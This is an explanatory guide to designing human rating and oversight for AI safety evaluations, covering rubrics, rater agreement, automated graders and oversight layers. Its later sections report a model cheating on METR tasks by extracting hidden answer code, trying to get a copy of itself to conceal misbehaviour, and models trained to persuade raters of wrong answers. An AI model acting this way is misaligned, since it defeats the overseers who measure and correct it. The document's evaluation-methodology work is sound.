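# Human judgement in AI robustness and safety evaluation: when to use it, how to design it, and how to tell whether it helps

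## What human judgement does in AI testing and oversight

Before an AI system is released, people judge its outputs in tests and decide what counts as a correct or safe answer. After release, people monitor the system and can correct or stop it. Regulators and developers rely on both forms of human judgement, and often call both "human in the loop".

*Robustness* is the extent to which a system keeps performing correctly when its inputs or conditions change, by accident or by attack. A program that detects bleeding in head CT scans is robust if it still detects it when the patient moved during the scan or the hospital buys a different scanner. Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues surveyed the research in *A.I. Robustness* (2022) and found that different fields interpret the word differently. Their survey also gives people a central role in evaluating robustness, since somebody has to judge whether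 the right answer stayed the same after the input changed.

A *safety evaluation* tests whether a system can do harmful things or tends to do them. Testers might send a chatbot several hundred requests for dangerous medical advice and count the replies that supply it. *Beyond Static AI Evaluations* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes harms, which have already happened, from risks, which combine the likelihood of a harm with its size. Most tests before release assess risks.

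In *human oversight*, people deliberately monitor an AI system, and can intervene, to reduce harm. For example, a radiologist exercises oversight by checking a scan that an AI program has flagged for a bleed, seeing none, and overruling the alert.

### The rater and the reviewer

A *rater* judges AI outputs in a test, so that the judgement serves as a measurement. A *reviewer* checks a system's outputs or actions in use and can change or stop them. The two are easily confused, as Baum and Laux (2026) show in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, because computer scientists use "human in the loop" for both an annotator who labels examples for a learning system and a manager who could overrule an algorithm's hiring recommendation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase to aviation, where the person prevents unintended harm, to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises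 an action, and to machine learning, where the person supplies feedback and labels. Pilots and weapons officers do a reviewer's work, while labelling is much closer to a rater's.

Reviewers depend especially on the work of raters. Raters usually supply the *reference answers*, which a test treats as correct, and a hospital or company then uses the test result to decide how much checking the system needs. If the reference answers are wrong, reviewers' errors can go unnoticed.

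Suppose a hospital tests a bleed detector on 1,000 scans (the figures are invented). Fifty scans show a bleed, but ten of the bleeds are faint, and the raters mark those ten scans as clean. The detector flags 38 of the 40 bleeds that the raters marked and none of the faint ones, so its measured detection rate is 95% (38 of 40), but its true rate is 76% (38 of 50). The hospital relies on the 95% figure and gives its radiologists little time to review scans the detector doesn't flag. It then scores the radiologists against the same reference answers. A radiologist who spots four of the faint bleeds and overrules the detector is charged with four false alarms, while one who misses all ten has no errors recorded on those scans.

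Wrong reference answers are common. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspect labels in ten popular test sets, had people check them, and found that on average at least 3.3% of labels were wrong. Correcting or removing the bad labels did not change the ranking of the models. Imperfect labels may therefore be good enough for a buyer who only wants the better of two systems, but not for one who needs a system's error rate to decide how many reviewers to hire.

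### In, on and over the loop

Three spatial terms are usually used to describe a reviewer's position. A person *in the loop* must act before the AI's output takes effect. A person *on the loop* watches the system run by itself and can step in. A person *over the loop* sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance, but does not follow individual decisions.

Baum and Laux replace the image with a causal test, which asks what happens if the person does nothing. A person is in the loop if the system produces no output without their contribution, and on the loop if the system carries on by default unless they intervene. They illustrate the difference with two neighbouring steps on a well-known scale of automation. At the lower step, the computer acts only if the person approves. At the next, it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. The two steps look almost the same on a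 screen, but if the reviewer is away, the computer does not act at the lower step and goes ahead at the higher one.

Sources disagree on what "over the loop" means. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses it in the sense above. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, from Singapore's data protection regulator (PDPC), treats it as a synonym of "on the loop", giving the example of a driver who changes a navigation system's route mid-trip. *Principles into Practice*, which deals with military AI, uses it for strategic oversight, perhaps with less power to intervene. In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) add "in command" for the person with ultimate authority. But their example looks like a gate, since a researcher approves, modifies or rejects an AI's predictions of safety risks in a clinical trial. Whichever label a specification uses,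 it is safer if it states what happens when the person does nothing.

According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, having a person approve every decision gives the strongest control but is the slowest option, and it decays into rubber-stamping as volume rises. Having a person watch for exceptions is faster, but their vigilance fades. Aggregate review can handle large volumes but finds harm to individuals late. The same work recommends combining the three according to the stakes, with individual approval reserved for cases that exceed a certain value or involve vulnerable people. It also holds that nobody can approve every action of an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out long tasks. Designers can still require approval for the few actions with serious consequences. For the rest, the person watching needs some signal that distinguishes bad actions from merely unusual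 ones.

Some decisions happen too fast for a person to approve or stop them. Baum and Laux give the example of an autonomous vehicle braking in an emergency. A person can still set the sensitivity of the brakes beforehand and revise it after seeing how the vehicle behaves, which Baum and Laux call anticipatory control.

Their more contentious claim is that requiring someone's approval does not by itself make that person an overseer. Someone who must click "approve" on every case, and does so without looking, meets the requirement but isn't supervising anything. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study of oversight work, adopts this account. PDPC, by contrast, describes oversight in the loop as "active and involved". Most of this disagreement is resolved by recognising that the same person can be both approver and overseer. Baum and Laux allow for that,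 though they warn that someone who runs a process may lose the critical distance needed to check it.

### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), drawing on research with people, distinguishes two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when a program marks a bleed that is not there and the radiologist reports it. In an error of omission, a person misses something the program did not flag, as when a radiologist skims an unmarked scan and sends the patient home with an undetected bleed. Omissions are harder to find afterwards because there is nothing in the record to make anyone look again.

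*TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in EU institutions, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI-generated suggestions. When a suggestion was wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, even among the experienced ones. The publication also describes a program that police in Durham, England, began using in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers frequently followed its advice, although the decision was theirs. This is weaker evidence of bias than the mammogram experiment, because an officer who follows a correct score is behaving sensibly, whereas the researchers in the experiment knew which suggestions were wrong.

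EDPS concludes that when an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated, even if a person signs it. But teaching reviewers to distrust the machine is not a general solution. *Trusting the Tool* also describes the opposite failure, disuse, in which people ignore a useful aid, often after too many false alarms.

### A working definition of oversight

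*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest recent definition of human oversight. The definition came out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. It describes oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law indicates that they should. Several people or organisations often share the work, with or without technical support. Under this definition, oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe.

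Each part of this definition excludes some cases. An employee who happens to notice a fault is not overseeing the system, because nobody assigned them the task. Someone who watches a dashboard but cannot halt the system is only monitoring it. A reviewer who has both the task and the power to halt the system does not meet the last part of the definition if harm does not fall.

The definition allows three aims, each more demanding than the one before. Gaube and colleagues' example of AI support for reading head CT scans illustrates them. In *handover*, the least demanding, a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. If a scan never reaches the AI server, or the image is too poor to analyse, the radiologist reads it unaided. *Error detection* is harder because the radiologist must recognise that the AI's answer is wrong and decide whether to override it. *Synergy*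 requires the radiologist to override the wrong answers and leave the right ones alone, well enough that person and AI together do better than either alone. Such pairs often fail to achieve this.

Detecting an AI's errors is not enough to achieve synergy. If an AI is wrong on 60 of 1,000 scans, a radiologist who corrects 30 of those has detected half the errors. But if the radiologist also overturns 40 correct answers, the total rises from 60 errors to 70.

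Oversight also works on different timescales, and Gaube and colleagues argue for at least three layers. In the CT example they look like this:

| Layer | Who does it | What they watch | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The radiologist reporting the scan | The AI's flags and confidence scores, compared with the image and the patient's history | Override or ignore the output, seek a second opinion, alert the clinical team |
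| Systemic | Senior radiologists, clinical safety teams, system designers | Alert rates, clusters of overrides, incident reports, changes after a software update | Recalibrate or retrain the model, change the interface or training, restrict or suspend use |
| Compliance | Compliance officers, regulators, accreditation bodies | Audit findings, reports of adverse events, signs of use outside the approved purpose | Order retraining, restrict deployment, withdraw certification |

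One person may fill several of these roles. The reporting radiologist both uses the tool and oversees it, a combination that worries Baum and Laux. They see an independent systemic layer as one remedy. A senior radiologist in a higher layer who rereads a sample of finished reports to estimate an error rate is also acting as a rater, and a mistake in that measurement distorts the assessment of everyone in the layers below.

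Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a documentation template and applied it to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, the template exposed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other. Finding such a risk is useful, but it is not yet evidence that organisations which adopt the framework suffer less harm.

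### Why frameworks call on people at all

Frameworks for AI testing and oversight call for human judgement despite its drawbacks. People are slow and expensive, and automation bias makes them unreliable in just the cases that matter. The reasons for using them anyway tend to be given together.

The most common argument for human oversight is that tests miss errors. Gaube and colleagues read Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, as a way to mitigate the risks that remain after technical safeguards. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Ibrahim and colleagues add that testing a model in isolation misses problems that arise only when people use it. Both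 points support having a safeguard after release, but they don't show that a person is a good one. Showing that requires testing reviewers on cases with known answers, under realistic conditions, and counting both the errors they catch and the correct outputs they spoil. In *Position*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues go further and argue that evaluations should measure the human–AI team.

Other questions, such as how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed bleed, have no agreed answer. PDPC reports that Suade Labs, whose software prepares regulatory data for banks, tuned its model to prefer false positives to false negatives, then learned that some users wanted the reverse, so it kept a person in charge of the setting. Baum and Laux make the general point that there is no ground truth for "safe enough". An accuracy score cannot justify this kind of judgement. The relevant evidence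 is who made it, whether they resemble the people who bear the consequences, how much they disagreed, and how somebody turned the disagreement into a rule.

Accountability is the third reason, and the easiest for organisations to satisfy on paper. Someone should answer for a decision, explain it, and correct it if it is wrong. A person's mere presence may not achieve this and may be largely symbolic (Verfassungsblog, 2025). England's 2020 school grades suggest that human involvement can indeed be symbolic. The exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to EDPS, Ofqual's External Advisory Group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. Kandikatla and Radeljić also warn of a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest person is blamed for a failure that began in the system. The evidence for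 accountability is therefore whether reviewers have actual authority, time and information, whether records show interventions that changed an outcome, and whether the people affected obtained a remedy.

An organisation can have excellent evidence for one of these reasons and none for the others. A complete log of signatures shows who approved each scan report, but not whether anyone caught an error. A panel of patients can decide what rate of false alarms is acceptable even if none of them can spot a bleed on a scan.

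Someone specifying these roles starts with the ratings and the robustness requirements, because the later steps depend on them. They then work out whether a person can correct the AI at all, which cases that person should see, what the screen should show, and how to staff the job. They measure the result and write the requirement last, because a requirement is only as good as the measurement used to detect a breach.

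## Using people's ratings to measure safety

In most safety tests, somebody has to decide whether an output is acceptable. A team that uses human raters has to define the harm it is looking for and write a *rubric*, the questions and answer options that raters work from. It then chooses the raters, tries the task on a small sample, collects the ratings, checks how much the raters agree, and decides how to handle disagreements. Any of these decisions can change the result, sometimes by more than a new version of the model would.

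### Defining the harm

"Unsafe" is too vague to rate by itself. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) collected safety ratings of conversations in which a person tried to provoke a chatbot into an undesirable answer. It split safety into five categories: content that could directly lead to serious harm, bias that incites hatred, misinformation, political partisanship, and breaches of a content policy, such as promoting a brand. A team that cares mainly about physical injury would want the first category on its own, because a conversation is "unsafe" in the combined score whether it promotes a soft drink or gives instructions for self-harm.

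The same output can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. A table of maximum drug doses is routine for a pharmacist but can endanger someone in distress. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore recommend naming the risk, then describing who will use the model and for what, and only then choosing how to measure the risk. They also separate absolute risk from marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what people or existing technology already pose. A rater can see whether a reply contains dangerous instructions, but needs a comparison, such as the results of an ordinary web search, to judge whether the reply adds risk.

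For harms that depend on how people use a model, Ibrahim and colleagues recommend interactive evaluations, in which researchers watch people use it. For example, a model that often states falsehoods does less harm if its users notice and reject them.

### Writing the rubric

In the main part of DICES, each rater answered 16 safety questions about a conversation with "yes", "no" or "unsure", and an "other" option covered problems missing from the list. A single "yes" made that rater's overall verdict "unsafe". This rule is cautious, but it lets mistakes accumulate across questions. If a rater wrongly answers "yes" to 2% of questions, and the mistakes are independent, that rater will call 28% of safe conversations unsafe. Adding a question to this kind of rubric therefore makes the system look more dangerous even if the system hasn't changed.

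Scoring rules can have far larger effects. In June 2026 METR (2026), which evaluates AI models' capabilities, tried to estimate the *50% time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test had over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

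METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Somebody had to decide how to score such runs, and METR published the result under three rules:

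| How METR scored a run with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | none reported |

The model and its runs are the same in all three rows. The usual rule measures what the model achieves without cheating, but it may understate the model's ability, since a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Excluding the cheating runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust, and says the wording of prompts and tasks may affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

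Under the usual rule, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about the same as Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, as Transformer points out. A reader who saw only the 270-hour figure would have ranked it far ahead. The confidence intervals don't reflect this difference, because each covers the uncertainty under only one rule. Fixing the scoring rule before seeing any results is safer, as is publishing the results under plausible alternative rules.

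Some rubrics are written as code. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2024, gives a model a reported problem from a public software project and runs tests on the model's fix. Software engineers decided which problems were fair. They reviewed 1,699, with three engineers reviewing each problem independently, and kept 500.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The auditors picked problems an earlier model, o3, had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every flaw they flagged. At least 59.4% of the 138 problems had material flaws. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests accepted only one implementation, for example by requiring a function name the problem description never mentioned.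 In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the description had left out.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems the auditors checked, which they chose because a model kept failing them. It amounts to about 82 problems, or at least 16% of the benchmark's 500. If all 82 were impossible to pass honestly, the best honest score would be about 84%, and leading models had already reached 80.9%. OpenAI also found that the models it checked had seen some of the problems and solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark, and stopped reporting scores on it.

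Most teams take less care than to assign three experts to each problem. The experts still missed a lot, plausibly because a reviewer who already knows the accepted solution doesn't easily think of other correct ones. Other teams can copy the auditors' method by rechecking the items that the best systems keep failing, since some of those failures will be due to errors in the rubric.

### Choosing the raters

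Experts, ordinary users and the people a harm would affect may give different answers to the same question. Trust-and-safety specialists also rated the 350 conversations in the main part of DICES, and their label differed from the crowd's majority vote on 34% of them. The specialists said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe" on 30% of the conversations, while the reverse happened on 4%. Relying on lay raters alone would therefore have made the chatbot look considerably safer.

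The specialists weren't necessarily right. They were in-house staff who define rating guidelines, so they may have applied a company's policy while the crowd applied common sense. The specialists' labels are better for judging whether replies comply with the policy, but the crowd's may be better for judging what users would find harmful.

Ratings from a general crowd can also be misleading when a harm falls on a particular group. Aroyo and colleagues cite earlier research in which African American raters and LGBTQ raters gave significantly different toxicity ratings from people who belonged to neither group. Few studies plan for such differences. Ibrahim and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of people interacting with models and found that about half compared groups of users, often only after collecting the data. Few of the studies justified whom they had sampled. A team can at least record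 its raters' demographics. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) provides a field for this and uses DICES as an example.

Other outputs need raters with rare expertise. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examined whether AI agents could produce publishable research, a question that no automatic test can settle. The study used the research questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage and additional computing power to write its own paper. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

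The reviewers rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, and rated their own confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5. They were impressed by the literature reviews and by the agents' ability to run hundreds of hours of experiments, but they objected to the agents' judgement. One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, complained that the agent had tried a few unsuccessful signals and concluded too quickly that no useful signal existed. Only someone who knows the problem well can reliably spot this kind of mistake. Repeating one experiment with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reproduced nearly all the failures.

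These raters were not impartial, because they knew that an AI had written the papers and they had already answered the research question in their own way. Blind review by strangers avoids both problems but is unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, in 2014 and 2021, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Kirgis and colleagues accepted the risk of bias to get expert raters, and published the reviews so that other experts can challenge them. The verdicts on these papers were clear, but two research questions are too few to estimate how often agents would fail.

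### Piloting and collecting the ratings

A pilot on a few dozen outputs takes little effort and shows whether raters understand the questions. It works best when it includes clear cases, borderline cases and cases the team has already settled, and gives raters a box to explain each verdict. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) suggest that raters may disagree because they lack training or don't suit the task, because the guidelines are unclear, or because the question is inherently subjective. Better raters and clearer guidelines fix the first two problems, but disagreement over subjective questions will remain in the full run.

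Raters should not see one another's answers or an automated grader's verdict, since automation bias affects raters as well as reviewers. In the main part of DICES, 123 people each rated all 350 conversations, so differences between groups could not result from their having seen different conversations.

Aroyo and colleagues then removed 19 people for poor work. Some had given every conversation the same label, and others had worked suspiciously fast (the median time was 120 seconds per conversation). Such filters are necessary but can remove sincere people, because a rater who finds all 350 conversations acceptable gives the same labels as one who marks them all acceptable without reading. A team is less likely to exclude raters merely for disagreeing if it writes its exclusion rule in advance and bases it on speed and on a few items with obvious answers.

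Most projects use three to five raters per item. DICES kept 104, enough to check roughly what a small panel would have concluded. Suppose 40% of the population would call a certain reply unsafe. The majority of a large panel will call it safe, but a random panel of five will call it unsafe 32% of the time, so a small panel's label depends heavily on which raters are picked.

### Measuring agreement

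The simplest measure of agreement is the share of outputs on which two raters give the same answer, but this looks impressive whenever harm is rare. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement, and pₑ is the share expected if each rater assigned labels at random but at their usual rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

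Suppose two raters judge the same 100 replies from a medical chatbot. Both call 6 replies unsafe and both call 86 safe. Each flags 4 replies that the other passed. They agree on 92 replies, so pₒ is 0.92. Each rater flags 10% of replies, so by chance they would both flag 1% (0.1 × 0.1) and both pass 81% (0.9 × 0.9), which makes pₑ 0.82. Kappa is then (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.56, much lower than the raw agreement of 0.92. If one rater had passed every reply without reading it, they would still have agreed on 90 replies, but kappa would have been 0.

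For more than two raters, or when some ratings are missing, the usual measure of agreement is *Krippendorff's alpha*, which is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha can also give more weight to a disagreement between ratings of 1 and 5 than to one between 1 and 2.

High agreement shows that raters make the same judgements, which may include the same mistakes. If two radiologists with the same training both miss faint bleeds in the same ten scans and agree on every other scan, their kappa is 1, the score for perfect agreement. Raters who share a rubric, an employer or an education are likely to miss the same things, and adding more raters like them will not correct this.

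Agreement between raters can also mislead when every case is bad, because a rater who rejects everything will agree with one who judges well. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents had another AI review their drafts. It never recommended acceptance in some fifteen rounds, and its criticisms overlapped substantially with those of the human experts. But both papers were poor, so we can't tell whether the AI reviewer recognised bad work or would have rejected anything. Finding out requires a test set with both good and bad cases, identified by evidence other than the raters' judgements, such as a later scan that confirmed the bleed.

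### Resolving or keeping disagreement

An expert can settle some disagreements between raters by checking the facts. For example, if two raters differ on whether a stated dose exceeds the recommended maximum, a pharmacist can look up the maximum and correct the wrong label. But an expert's view on whether a joke about a religion is harmful is one more opinion and doesn't settle the disagreement.

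DICES is the standard reference for keeping the second kind of disagreement in safety data. Hate speech researchers had already questioned whether there is a single correct label. Aroyo and colleagues applied the argument to chatbot safety and collected enough ratings to study it. The dataset keeps every rater's answers along with their gender, age group and ethnicity, so anyone can later use a different rule to combine the ratings. Just over 60% of the individual ratings in the main part of the dataset were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

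The choice of rule matters most when raters disagree along group lines. Of the 104 raters in DICES, 23 were Black. In a hypothetical example, 16 of those 23 and 15 of the other 81 call a conversation unsafe. A majority vote would record it as safe because only 30% of all raters object, although 70% of the Black raters do. A rule that flags a conversation when at least half of any one group objects would flag this one, but its results are noisy for small groups. If one of the 13 multiracial raters in DICES changed their mind, that group's figure would move by almost 8 percentage points.

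Comparisons between groups also depend on the statistic used. Latine raters agreed among themselves significantly more than other groups did by one measure of reliability, but White raters did by two other measures. Aroyo and colleagues caution that more work is needed to separate sincere differences of view from the effects of carelessness and badly designed questions.

In *Creating and Evaluating Human-grounded AI Tools for Challenging and Trustworthy Text*, Sung (2025) asked people whether news headlines misrepresented the videos they introduced, and collected their reasons as well as their labels. In one case, everybody chose the same label but each person gave a different reason. The same could happen in a safety test. One rater might mark a reply about mixing medicines as unsafe because the dose is wrong, while another marks it unsafe because they think a chatbot should never discuss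 doses. These raters would disagree about a reply that gave the right dose. Reasons also help a team decide which disagreements to resolve, because an explanation will usually show when a rater has misread the conversation.

### When an automated grader may replace raters

An *automated grader*, usually a language model, costs cents per item. An expert can cost several dollars for each record of an AI agent's work, according to Martinon, Merad and Raki (2026), in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*. The obvious precaution is to compare the grader with people on a sample that nobody used to tune its instructions. Suppose a grader and a group of raters both judge 400 randomly chosen chatbot replies:

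| | People flag | People pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grader flags** | 18 | 8 | 26 |
| **Grader passes** | 2 | 372 | 374 |
| **Total** | 20 | 380 | 400 |

The grader and people agree on 97.5% of the replies, and kappa is 0.77, which researchers customarily call "substantial". However, the grader flags 30% more replies than people do. Many published papers stop after measuring agreement and analyse the grader's scores as if people had given them. If this grader flags 6% of 10,000 new replies, the standard formula gives a 95% interval of 5.5% to 6.5%. The interval is narrow because the sample is large, but it is centred on the grader's rate rather than the rate at which people would flag the replies.

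Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested this practice in simulations and found that it produces too many false findings. For many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect", probably because a grader whose scores closely match people's adds little noise, so even a small, consistent bias looks statistically significant. The risk also remained with kappa on yes/no labels. Arawjo also shows the problem in a real grader, whose "substantial agreement" with people would have led a researcher to publish a spurious result.

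#### The alternative annotator test

Kappa has no agreed pass mark. The test that Calderon and colleagues propose does have one, and it works as follows:

1. At least three raters and the grader label the same 50 to 100 outputs.
2. The team sets one rater aside and checks, output by output, how well the grader matches the remaining raters and how well the absent rater matches them.
3. It calculates the share of outputs on which the grader matches at least as well as the absent rater, and the share on which the rater matches at least as well as the grader. Ties count towards both.
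4. The grader beats that rater if its share is significantly higher than the rater's share minus an allowance, ε, which reflects the cost of human work. Calderon and colleagues use 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts.
5. The team repeats this for every rater and corrects for the number of comparisons. The grader passes if it beats at least half of them.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one model passed with at least one form of instructions. The results varied within a single task. In a set of skin-lesion images, every model that could process images passed on colour but struggled with shape. In a set of replies to queer teenagers who had asked for support, all the models passed on sensitivity, but all failed on four of the ten aspects. The models date from 2024, so the pass rates are out of date, but a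 team still has to test each question separately.

The allowance makes the basic test risky when harm is rare. Suppose three raters agree on all 100 outputs, of which 5 are harmful, and a useless grader passes everything. The grader ties with the absent rater on the 95 harmless outputs and loses on the other 5, so its share is 95% and the rater's is 100%. The gap of 0.05 is smaller than the allowance of 0.1, and with 100 outputs the difference between the gap and the allowance is significant even after the correction, so the grader beats all three raters without catching any harmful outputs. Calderon and colleagues offer a modification for unbalanced labels, and a safety team should use it or make sure the test set contains plenty of harmful outputs.

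They also propose a modification for minority opinions. In the basic version, a grader that always predicts the majority's label does as well as possible, so it would erase the disagreement that DICES preserves. Any grader that shares the raters' blind spots will also pass.

#### Prediction-powered inference

If the team only needs a rate, such as the share of replies that are harmful, it doesn't have to choose between people and the grader. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the grader on a large sample and people on a small one to correct it. Martinon and colleagues give the formula:

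θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f(Xⱼ) + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ))

The first term is the grader's average score over N outputs that only the grader scored. The second is the average gap between the human rating Y and the grader's score f(X) on n outputs that both scored. For a yes/no question, a flag counts as 1 and a pass as 0.

In the example, the grader flags 6% of 10,000 outputs. On the 400 outputs that people also rated, people flagged 20 and the grader flagged 26, so the average gap is −6/400, or −1.5 percentage points. The corrected rate is 6.0 − 1.5 = 4.5%.

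The uncertainty comes from both samples. Among the 400, the gap is −1 for the 8 outputs that only the grader flagged, +1 for the 2 that only people flagged, and 0 for the other 390. Its variance is 10/400 − 0.015², about 0.0248, and dividing by 400 gives 0.000062. The 10,000 outputs add 0.06 × 0.94 / 10,000, or 0.0000056. The square root of the sum is the standard error, 0.82 points, so the 95% interval is 4.5% plus or minus 1.96 × 0.82, or 1.6 points.

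The human ratings alone would have given 5.0%, plus or minus 2.1 points. The combined estimate is lower because the grader flagged 6.5% of the 400 replies but only 6.0% of the 10,000, which suggests that the 400 happened to contain slightly more harmful-looking replies than usual. The team would have needed about 700 human ratings to get an equally narrow interval without the grader. A refined version of the method, PPI++, multiplies the grader's contribution by a weight calculated from the data. Here the weight is about two thirds, giving an estimate of 4.7%, plus or minus 1.4 points.

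With a poor grader, the interval gets wider but remains valid. As a rule of thumb, Arawjo suggests that a grader is worth using if the squared correlation between its scores and the human ratings is 0.4 or above, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. In the example, the squared correlation is 0.60.

The method requires the team to pick the outputs that people rate at random from the same population as the rest, and to exclude any used to train the grader. Martinon and colleagues advise at least 50 human labels for the standard interval and a resampling method for fewer. Arawjo's software reports nothing with fewer than 15. Even with 400 labels, the correction in the example depends on only ten outputs where people and the grader disagreed, so those ten are worth reading.

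Many teams would rather have people rate only the outputs on which the grader has low confidence. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) compared three ways of estimating a grader's confidence on students' science answers, and asking the model how confident it was worked best. However, the confidence scores bunched near the top of the scale, so a threshold that sounds strict may send people almost no outputs. Outputs selected by confidence are also no longer a random sample. The correction can still work if every output has a known chance of selection and the analysis weights the ratings to match. This is harder when earlier ratings affect which outputs are rated next. Most versions of the method assume this doesn't happen, as *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes, though some recent ones allow it.

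An automated grader can make most of the judgements needed to estimate a rate or compare two systems, as long as people keep rating a random sample and rate a new sample whenever the model, the grader or the users change. Dropping human raters altogether would be justified only if the question has answers that somebody can check and the grader passes on a test set with many harmful outputs. When ratings record what a community finds acceptable, a grader can at best predict them.

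### What raters miss

All these corrections assume the human ratings are correct. If hurried raters miss a quarter of the harmful replies and flag no harmless ones, the true rate is 6%, not the corrected 4.5%. Collecting more ratings from the same hurried raters would narrow the interval but would not correct this error.

People's ratings are a less reliable measure of safety when a model's outputs are persuasive. In an early experiment, Wen and colleagues (2024) gave people limited time to judge answers from language models before and after training on human feedback. The training made the models better at convincing people but not better at the tasks, so people accepted more wrong answers. The models were weak by current standards, but the same problem can occur in stronger ones, because training on approval rewards any answer people approve of, including wrong answers that sound right.

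Evidence from 2026 shows that raters also need to know how a system reached its result. Anyone who looked only at the final score would have counted some of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs as successes. OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues didn't hide or misrepresent their experiments, but one reviewer found the writing so dense and hedged that it obscured what they had done. Reviewers who had spent months on the same question worked it out anyway. A conference reviewer with a few hours might not have, and NeurIPS doesn't expect its reviewers to check every line.

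A team can test whether its raters have enough time to catch errors by mixing in outputs that are fluent, confident and known to be wrong, then comparing how many the raters accept at the normal pace and with twice the time. If the extra time makes a large difference, it is better to have people rate fewer outputs slowly and use the automated grader for the rest. Raters of long agent runs also need the logs. People who review the outputs of deployed systems face the same pressures, along with staffing and workload constraints.

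### What human red-teamers find

*Red-teamers* deliberately try to make a system misbehave. They can notice an odd reply and pursue it, whereas an automated test checks only for failures that somebody anticipated. The DICES conversations came from a red-teaming exercise in which people had up to five turns to draw out an unsafe answer. Experts still rated more than 40% of the conversations in the main part of the dataset as benign, so red-teaming often fails to produce an unsafe answer.

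Besides harms that arise only in use, people can find harms they recognise from their own experience. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that these include biases that a developer from another background would not think to test for. This is a reason to prefer a varied team to a large one. We can't tell from this argument how much more people find than a good automated search.

Automated red-teaming can test far more cases than human red-teaming. When OpenAI checked whether models had memorised SWE-bench Verified, it had GPT-5 question three other models about every problem, adjusting its approach over as many as 15 turns. Another model graded the severity of what the questioning revealed, and people then reviewed the strong cases that OpenAI published. Automation suited this task because the target was precise and a program could detect success. People do better when nobody knows in advance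 what the failure will look like.

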